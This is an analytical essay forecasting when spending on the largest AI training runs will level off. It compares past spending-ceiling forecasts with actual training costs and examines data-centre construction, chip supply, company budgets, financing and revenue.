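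A reasonable estimate from these cases is a 60% to 90% chance that spending on the largest training runs will level off or fall relative to the economy once the rapid rise ends. The remaining probability is mostly for a slower but lasting rise, as with chip factories. These cases support a spending plateau more than the breaks in the compute record do, because after each break training compute kept growing much faster than chips got cheaper. But those breaks all came while spending was a tiny share of the economy, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when that share becomes large.

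The same cases don't show when AI's rise will end. Five of the six public budgets rose for seven years or less, but training compute has been growing rapidly since about 2010 to 2012. If AI had followed the typical pattern, its rise would have ended before GPT-3. Only the Human Genome Project's budget rose for about as long as training compute has, and it peaked at 0.004% of GDP. The peak shares of GDP don't settle the timing either, because they range from 0.004% to the railways' 6%. Spending that grew 3.5x a year would take almost six years to cover that range.

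## Setting a spending ceiling, and how past ceilings fared

A forecaster can set a spending ceiling at a company's budget, or at the peak share of GDP spent on a past project, and then calculate when the largest training run would cost that much. Those shares of GDP vary widely. Forecasters have used this method several times since 2018 and correctly concluded that the growth of the 2010s couldn't last. But that growth ended while training runs still cost a tiny fraction of any ceiling they had set. Spending then kept rising, and forecasts that it would stay nearly flat soon proved far too low.

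### The calculation

The method needs three numbers: the cost of the largest run today (c), the factor by which that cost grows each year (g), and the most that anyone would spend on one run (K). The cost reaches the ceiling after T years:

T = log(K/c) / log(g)

If a training run costs $1 billion today and costs grow 3.5x a year, they would reach a $100 billion ceiling in 3.7 years. A ceiling set as a share of GDP rises with the economy, so the forecaster divides the annual cost growth factor, g, by the economy's growth factor. With GDP growing 3% a year, costs would reach the ceiling in 3.8 years.

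As with Price's logistic curve, raising the spending ceiling tenfold lets growth continue for only 1.8 more years if costs grow 3.5x a year, or 6.6 more years if they double every two years.

### Carey's two ceilings

Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, which covers more than the final run. He estimated this cost in two ways. First, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too, so Carey put AlphaGo Zero's share at $10 million to $30 million. Second, the final run alone would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental price. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, or roughly $3 million, and that experiments brought the total to between $3 million and $10 million.

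For private companies, he set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in 2017. To reach it, a company would have to put its entire research budget into one experiment. His government ceiling was 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion.

| Ceiling | Multiple of $10 million | Costs rise tenfold every 1.1 years | Costs rise tenfold every 1.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
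| $20 billion | 2,000 | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| $200 billion | 20,000 | 4.9 years | 6.0 years |

Counting from his July 2018 post, the trend would have hit the private ceiling by early 2023 and the government ceiling by mid-2024. He allowed another three to four years in case specialised chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper, which gave him his upper limit of ten years.

Carey's footnotes contain a small error. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, but he used 0.97 as the yearly rate. With the correct rate, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and all four dates come three to six months earlier. Replacing his 1% of GDP with the Manhattan Project's actual peak share of 0.4% would make the government dates about another half a year earlier. Neither change affects his conclusion.

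He described his figures as upper bounds and noted that the trend could stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less useful than companies expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, and had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology. If training compute had kept growing at that pace after AlphaGo Zero, a run in mid-2023 would have used about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

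### The CSET projection

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in a January 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. They extended OpenAI's 2018 trend and priced the computing at Google's public rate for its AI chips. On that trend, the largest training run would have cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021. They compared the projected costs for later years with those of several large projects instead of choosing a single ceiling.

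| Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparison | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme | October 2024 |
| All of US GDP | | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser overstate the Apollo programme's annual cost. The 2.2% they give as its share of GDP was its peak share of federal spending, and its actual share of GDP was about 0.4%. Costs on the trend were rising so fast that they would reach the correct share only eight months earlier. Even if cheaper chips doubled the computation a dollar bought every two years, costs would reach US GDP only slightly later, in May 2027.

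Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected it had already broken. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They expected growth to slow gradually and progress to depend more on better algorithms.

They also estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, their stand-in for GPT-4, would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and cost about $200 million. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had taken about half that much compute to train. Their estimate was much closer to the actual figure than the trend was, which had implied a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021.

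### Cotra's path and the superforecasters' answers

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote a report on when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. She used a spending ceiling to set the growth rate as well as the end point. In her main forecast, the cost of the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of GDP in the early 2040s. After that, it grows with the economy.

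Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains how Cotra arrived at the doubling time for spending. The richest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values of close to $1 trillion, and they could perhaps borrow up to half their market value. Cotra reasoned that by 2040 such a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build transformative AI. She assumed that the project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5.

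Cotra also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, possibly in secret. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced much lower forecasts. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). About 30 of the superforecasters estimated compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median answer for 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years, or growth of 8.6% a year, from the answers for 2024 and 2050. This is close to a spending plateau and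 implies that compute for the largest experiment would cost only about $300 million in 2050.

Many of the superforecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Their teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. One team cited a post from AI Impacts, the site that had published Carey's analysis, to support its claim that growth couldn't last much longer. Participants with higher forecasts started from company budgets or the costs of past megaprojects and expected competition to push spending towards those levels. The experts' answers tended to be about ten times closer to Cotra's.

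Cotra had allowed for secret training runs. The superforecasters didn't mention the possibility in their written arguments, although the question counted unreleased models. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 but hadn't announced it.

### What the largest runs have cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a final training run in two ways. The first adds the cost of electricity to the value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear, so new hardware loses about 8% of its purchase price over a three-month run. The second multiplies the hours of chip use by the hourly rental price, which gives results about twice as high on average.

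For GPT-4, the possible figures differ by a factor of 20:

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at rental prices, using the average ratio of two | About $80 million |
| Hardware used across all experiments and training | $90 million |
| Buying the training hardware | $800 million |

These costs exclude staff pay, which made up 29% to 49% of total development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. Gemini Ultra's final run cost $30 million by the first method. The run used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4's, but Google used its own chips, which cost the company less than buying another supplier's.

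For Grok 4, Epoch AI used both methods and got $490 million each time. The rental calculation multiplies 246 million hours of H100 use by about $2 an hour. The estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra also uses rental prices.

From GPT-4 to Astra, the cost of the largest run grew 2.1x to 2.5x a year if GPT-4 cost $40 million, or 1.7x to 2.1x if it cost $80 million. Both ranges are well below the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI gives for training costs. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data fits the lower rates better, with the inflation-adjusted record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. A forecaster who uses 3.5x for the most expensive run may therefore set too early a date for reaching the ceiling.

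### How the forecasts compare with Grok 4

All the forecasts can be compared on one date, Grok 4's release in July 2025. The first two rows show what would have happened if growth had never slowed, which neither Carey nor CSET expected.

| Forecast or trend | Largest run in July 2025 | Multiple of Grok 4's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carey's trend, continued | $1 trillion to $16 trillion | 2,200 to 32,000 |
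| CSET's trend, continued | $2.4 trillion | 4,800 |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 2 |
| Trend from Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $310 million | 0.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $36 million | 0.07 |

Carey and CSET were right that the trend would break. But Epoch AI's best estimate is that the slowdown began in January 2018, six months before Carey's post. The most expensive known experiment at that point cost about 1/2,000 of his ceiling on private spending, so growth was not constrained by what the richest companies could afford.

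Spending didn't level off after the slowdown. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Grok 4's final run cost about 160 times Carey's $3 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but only 2.5% of his ceiling for private spending.

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about twice Grok 4's cost, or 2.5 times after adjusting for inflation, which is good for a forecast made five years earlier. Her near-term forecasts were less accurate, since no known run came close to $20 million in 2020. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million.

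It is too early to judge Cotra's assumption that costs would grow 1.41x a year after 2025. From Grok 4 to Astra they grew somewhere between 1.0x and 1.8x a year, which is consistent with her forecast, but from GPT-4 to Grok 4 they grew 2.2x to 2.9x a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated growth in effective compute. That measure combines spending with chip prices, training time and better algorithms, so the underestimate may not have come from spending.

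The superforecasters' median for 2024 was less than a tenth of the actual figure if we count GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained largely that year for nearly $500 million. Grok 4 then cost more than their implied figure for 2050, about 25 years early. They had wrongly assumed that published costs, which had been stable for a few years, would stay near that level. Expecting a slowdown was reasonable, and growth had slowed since 2018, but it was still faster than a doubling every year.

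Industry insiders sometimes overestimated spending. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The best estimates for GPT-4.5 are about half that.

The trend that Cottier and colleagues published in 2024 has held up best. Extending it from GPT-4 at 2.4x a year implies a training run costing about $860 million in September 2026, which is within the range for Astra. However, they were looking only two or three years ahead and had much better cost data than the earlier forecasters.

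### A ceiling for a company and a ceiling for a run

OpenAI and Anthropic are each spending at an annual rate at least twice the research budgets on which Carey based his $20 billion limit. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

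Single runs still cost $1 billion or less. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024 was about ten times the cost of a final run. At that ratio, a $20 billion final run would need a $200 billion budget. The ratio is at the high end of Cotra's assumption that a project costs two to ten times as much as its final run. A forecaster who bases a ceiling on a company's budget has to divide the budget by a factor like this to compare it with the cost of a run. At current growth rates, the choice of factor changes the date when runs reach the ceiling by up to two years.

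Profits are also a poor guide to the spending ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn and possibly more than they could raise by themselves.

### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho started from a spending level and calculated how much training compute it would buy. In July 2025, they considered a US government project that would take over most of the country's AI chips and spend 0.8% of GDP a year, the same share as NASA at its peak. That comes to $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that 80% would go to hardware, that price-performance would improve 1.3x a year, and that an H100 provided 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar:

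0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

In 100 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, this hardware would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho checked the result against Nvidia's sales. If the project combined existing American chips with expected purchases through 2027, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They calculated that these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time. With the utilisation and precision from their first calculation, the figure is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and 200 times Astra's estimated compute.

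They thought that electricity wouldn't prevent this, because the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that American companies planned to install in 2027. But the 7.4 gigawatts is based partly on 40% utilisation, and chips running at 40% of their peak speed use much more than 40% of their peak power. Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate assumes about 75% of peak power. At that level, the project would need nearly 14 gigawatts, more than the planned gas plants could supply.

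Berg and Ho assumed strong political support for such a project but didn't predict that one would happen. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for test runs before training a much larger model. They also estimated that pooling the chips in one organisation, without extra money, would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

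Even without a national project, AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about four times what Berg and Ho assumed, but it is spread across many companies and uses, so no single training run gets more than a small part of it.

Whether their project would exceed a $100 billion ceiling depends on how cost is measured. Its hardware would cost about $585 billion, but a 100-day run would use up only about $50 billion of that hardware's value by Cottier and colleagues' method.

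### A latest date for the slowdown

The table repeats this calculation with current costs. It starts from $700 million for Astra in September 2026, which is the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. For each ceiling, it gives the year in which the largest run would reach it.

| Ceiling for one run | Costs grow 2.4x a year | Costs grow 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Carey's private ceiling) | 2030 | 2029 |
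| $100 billion (Cotra's figure for 2040) | 2032 | 2030 |
| $300 billion (about 1% of US GDP) | 2033 | 2031 |

Each date is the latest by which growth must slow if the ceiling is right. The calculation doesn't show what happens before then, because every path that stays below the ceiling is consistent with it. For example, spending that grows 3.5x a year would reach the $20 billion ceiling in the first half of 2029. Spending could instead stay at $700 million until then, or grow at Cotra's rate to about $1.8 billion. Spending on the highest of these three paths would end up 28 times that on the lowest, and training compute would differ by the same factor, since chip prices would be the same on each path.

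Forecasters can therefore use a ceiling to rule out the highest spending paths, but it isn't a reason to expect spending to get close to the ceiling. The superforecasters' results show that it isn't a reason to expect a plateau soon either. To estimate how likely each path below the ceiling is, forecasters need other evidence, such as the sources of past growth and the computing capacity that companies are building.

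Even the latest date is uncertain because the ceiling can rise. If AI revenue grows quickly, investors may pay for runs that look absurd today, as Carey's $20 billion did compared with 2017 research budgets. But the faster costs grow, the less time a higher ceiling adds. In the five-year example, continuing the trend requires a run costing about $210 billion, or 0.7% of US GDP, in July 2030. A ceiling of 1% of GDP would still allow this, but a ceiling of $100 billion would require spending growth to slow before then.

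## Checking what is already paid for and being built

A spending ceiling allows many growth paths, but a forecaster can narrow them for the next two or three years by counting what companies are building. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to finish, so companies have already ordered or started most of the capacity that will train models in 2027 and 2028. Chip sales, building sites and budgets suggest that computing capacity will grow roughly 2x to 4x a year over that period. Growth after 2028 depends on whether customers and lenders keep paying for more.

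### What construction can and can't show

Past training runs are hard to extrapolate from because the data scatter by up to fivefold and developers disclose very little. Construction sites are much easier to observe. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to follow 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build. Chips go into use soon after delivery. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

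Spending is also fairly predictable over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest technology companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is a modest test, because the companies announce their budgets in advance and the quarter was already under way.

A site's capacity limits the size of a training run there, but the developer decides how much of it to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s from December 2025 to May 2026. That equals the computing power of the 100,000 newer chips that trained Astra, so its training run may have used the whole site as it stood that spring. Epoch AI's June schedule showed Abilene reaching 1 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, or about 400,000 of the newer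 chips, which is the number Huang gave for OpenAI's next run. The building schedule makes his figure plausible, though OpenAI could divide the site between several jobs.

### Chips sold and sites under construction

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That growth may have slowed during this period, but Epoch AI found the change statistically insignificant and thinks it could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet counted any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

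Shipments of the chips Google develops with Broadcom have recently grown much faster. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter, and about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

The table lists some of the sites that have held the record for computing capacity at one location, and the sites due to take it next.

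| Date | Site | Owner | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (planned) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

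The record grew about 3.5x a year from Colossus 1 to November 2026, and would grow 2.2x a year from then to Hyperion. Part of this apparent slowdown could disappear if researchers find more sites or owners enlarge existing ones, but construction delays would increase it.

If Meta used all of Hyperion for a single 100-day run, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 13 times Astra's estimated compute. Growth of 5x a year from Astra would reach that size in April 2028, about the earliest Meta could finish the run. By then, the trend line from Grok 4 would be three times higher. The planned sites therefore allow the fivefold trend to continue from Astra only if a developer uses almost all of the largest site for a single run, combines several sites, or moves to 8-bit arithmetic.

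### Company budgets and plans

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their investment equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. Some of that money went abroad or to things other than AI. Epoch AI's narrower measure, which covers investment in data centres, hardware and networking within the US economy, was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter.

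Analysts expect the five companies to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027. The third quarter's pace was already $920 billion a year, so a total only slightly above $1 trillion would mean that spending growth had nearly stopped.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence ranges from disclosures to rumours, and a forecaster shouldn't give all of it the same weight.

| Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
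| OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI will spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 | Testimony by its president |
| OpenAI will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 | Internal company forecast |
| OpenAI will put about $600 billion into chips and data centres by the end of the decade | Company plan, known from a press report |
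| Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | Estimate in an internal OpenAI memo |
| OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 | Outside forecasts |

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. That spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Part of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing power, since the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

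OpenAI's plans for later years imply slower growth. If its power capacity reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it would have grown 2.5x a year, compared with 3x in 2024 and 2025. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI, so the extra 10 gigawatts would cost around $380 billion. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so its partners would have to provide most of that money upfront.

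In April, Quartz (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of the $600 billion plan. If the plan covers 2026 to 2030 and includes the $50 billion for 2026, OpenAI's spending would need to grow only about 45% a year after 2026. With chips improving 1.49x a year, the compute it could buy would grow about 2.2x a year. OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, so it may have raised the plan since then.

Anthropic's budget seems to be shifting towards research. In 2025, it spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, so training was 60% of the two combined. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish article based on the Financial Times, puts the share that isn't for paying customers at about 75%. If the two figures are comparable and total spending rose fourfold, research and training spending rose about fivefold.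 The article also puts Anthropic's future commitments at 9,100 billion kronor (roughly $900 billion) over many years.

### The lead-time argument

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because larger projects have longer lead times. They count lead time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

Edelman and Ho begin with uncertainty about returns. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors could lose most of it if demand fell short. One economic model implies that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately, but they doubt that result. They also point out that people reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024.

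Cautious investors would instead expand in stages of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before paying for the next. Each stage then takes at least as long as its lead time. Edelman and Ho estimated the lead times from the main obstacle at each level of investment:

| Main constraint | One company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
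| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Across the whole table, lead time rises by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

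A simple formula reproduces both dates:

years to reach $1 trillion = (x + kx²/2) / r

Here x is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, log₁₀(1,000/15) = 1.82; r is the growth rate without delays, in orders of magnitude a year; and k is the number of years that each tenfold increase adds to the lead time. The formula assumes that one year's growth takes a year at first and longer as the company expands. Growth of 2.2x a year gives r = 0.34. The remaining growth then takes 5.3 years without added lead time and 10.2 years with k = 1. The table starts from mid-2025.

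| Growth without delays | No added lead time | 4 months per tenfold | 1 year per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x a year | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3x a year | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |

I included the four-month column because Edelman and Ho thought four months was a plausible lower figure. They gave the higher figure as a year in most of the essay but as eight months near the end.

OpenAI has since grown much faster than they assumed. They based their 2.2x on its compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. It spent about $16 billion in 2025 and committed to roughly three times as much for 2026. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If lead times had already become the main limit, growth should have fallen below 2.2x.

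Long lead times delay the start of growth without reducing its rate if investors pay for the next stage while builders are still working on the last one. For example, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI found that Anthropic then arranged much of the debt before its revenue surged in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could also rent capacity that others had already built, with almost no lead time.

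Some projects are also moving faster than Edelman and Ho expected. They cited 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Although the dates may refer to different stages of the project, a two-year difference is hard to explain if lead times are rapidly getting longer.

The argument could still apply later. Developers can't rent spare capacity forever, and new chip factories have the longest lead times in the table. Edelman and Ho also limited their claim to a company's total compute. They expected training runs to keep growing 5x a year for another year or two as developers gave those runs a larger share of that compute.

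### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

A year earlier, Epoch AI had examined whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
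| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Latency is the minimum time each training step takes. Developers can process more data per step, but beyond a certain amount this helps less and less, so a very large model needs more steps than fit into the available time.

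Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the most likely obstacle. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected a fourfold gain from more efficient chips, a twofold gain from 8-bit arithmetic and a threefold gain from longer training, for a combined gain of 24-fold. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

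AI companies have since found power faster than Epoch AI anticipated in its study. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to 30 in 2030. Outside forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic alone a combined 10 to 12 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The most power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and is now close to 1 gigawatt. If that pace continued, one site would reach 5 gigawatts, the top of the study's range, in late 2028.

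Chip supply is roughly on course. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total grew 2.5x a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. The study assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the supply. That would be 78 million to 312 million H100 equivalents, which is within the study's range for a single training run.

Training runs haven't lengthened as much as Epoch AI expected. A 5-gigawatt site could deliver 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only if the run lasted more than 300 days, and Astra's run took three to four months. In 100 days, the site would deliver about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The data limit has become harder to interpret because models now generate much of their own training data.

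To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5x a year from Astra. The physical limits still appear to allow this. The larger doubt is whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required, which the study didn't try to predict.

### What could end the growth early

The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centres with cash from their ordinary business. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than that cash covers, according to Understanding AI, and for Google this is the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The generative AI industry earns somewhat under $200 billion a year, while the five largest investors are spending at a rate of $920 billion a year. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because the chips will work for several years and also run services such as advertising, but much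 of the construction still depends on revenue that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic's financing shows how much risk lenders will take. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion, with partial support from Google. The trade publication Forkast reports a larger total of $71 billion in private credit within two months.

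Guarantees like these make borrowing cheaper, but they concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google might have to cover Anthropic's payments while their own sales of chips and computing were falling. Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so signing a deal doesn't mean the money has been spent.

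Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said it was better to lose customers in the short term than to overestimate demand, buy too much compute and go bankrupt, according to Tech Brew (2026). A developer that thinks this way could cut its orders even if revenue fell only slightly short of expectations.

Shortages of memory and power could slow construction even if funding continued. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52% in early 2024. Local opposition to data centres is also growing, and many candidates campaigned against them in the November 2026 US elections.

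OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused the remaining tool-use training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

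These pauses don't seem to have reduced investment. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the quarter of its pause. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In November, the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A binding agreement between companies or governments could have a much larger effect than either company's pause.

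### Whether revenue can keep up

Revenue is the best reason to expect construction to continue. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total would be slightly lower if Anthropic, like OpenAI, counted only its own share of sales through cloud companies instead of the full price.

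By these figures, the two companies' revenue is about as large as their compute spending, which is roughly $90 billion a year if OpenAI keeps to its $50 billion budget. They also have staff and other costs, so they still need investors. But if revenue keeps tripling, it can support compute spending that grows 3x to 4x a year for a while. If revenue growth fell to 50% a year, the companies would need to borrow far more or scale back their plans.

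Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, and the surge in revenue could fade once most potential customers have adopted them, as it did after ChatGPT's launch, or each improvement in capability could bring in a new wave of customers. Neither You nor Bye knows which is more likely. Growth may already have eased slightly, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. If revenue grew 3x a year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

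Demand for computing currently exceeds supply. According to estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter, the number of tokens customers want is growing about 10x a year, while the number the world's chips can produce is growing 3x to 4x. The shortage gives companies a reason to keep building. It also means they forgo more revenue when they use chips for training instead of serving customers, so the largest training run could stop growing even as the industry keeps expanding.

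### Telling a delay from a plateau

Construction delays, transitions between chip generations and short safety pauses postpone growth without ending it. If training compute is growing 5x a year, a two-week pause leaves it 6% below where it would have been, and a three-month pause leaves it a third below. The loss can be temporary, because chips keep arriving during the pause and the next run can use them. Shortages of power or memory that last for years would lower the growth rate, producing a kink in the trend. A lasting plateau would require companies to stop increasing their orders, most likely because revenue or credit fell short of their expectations.

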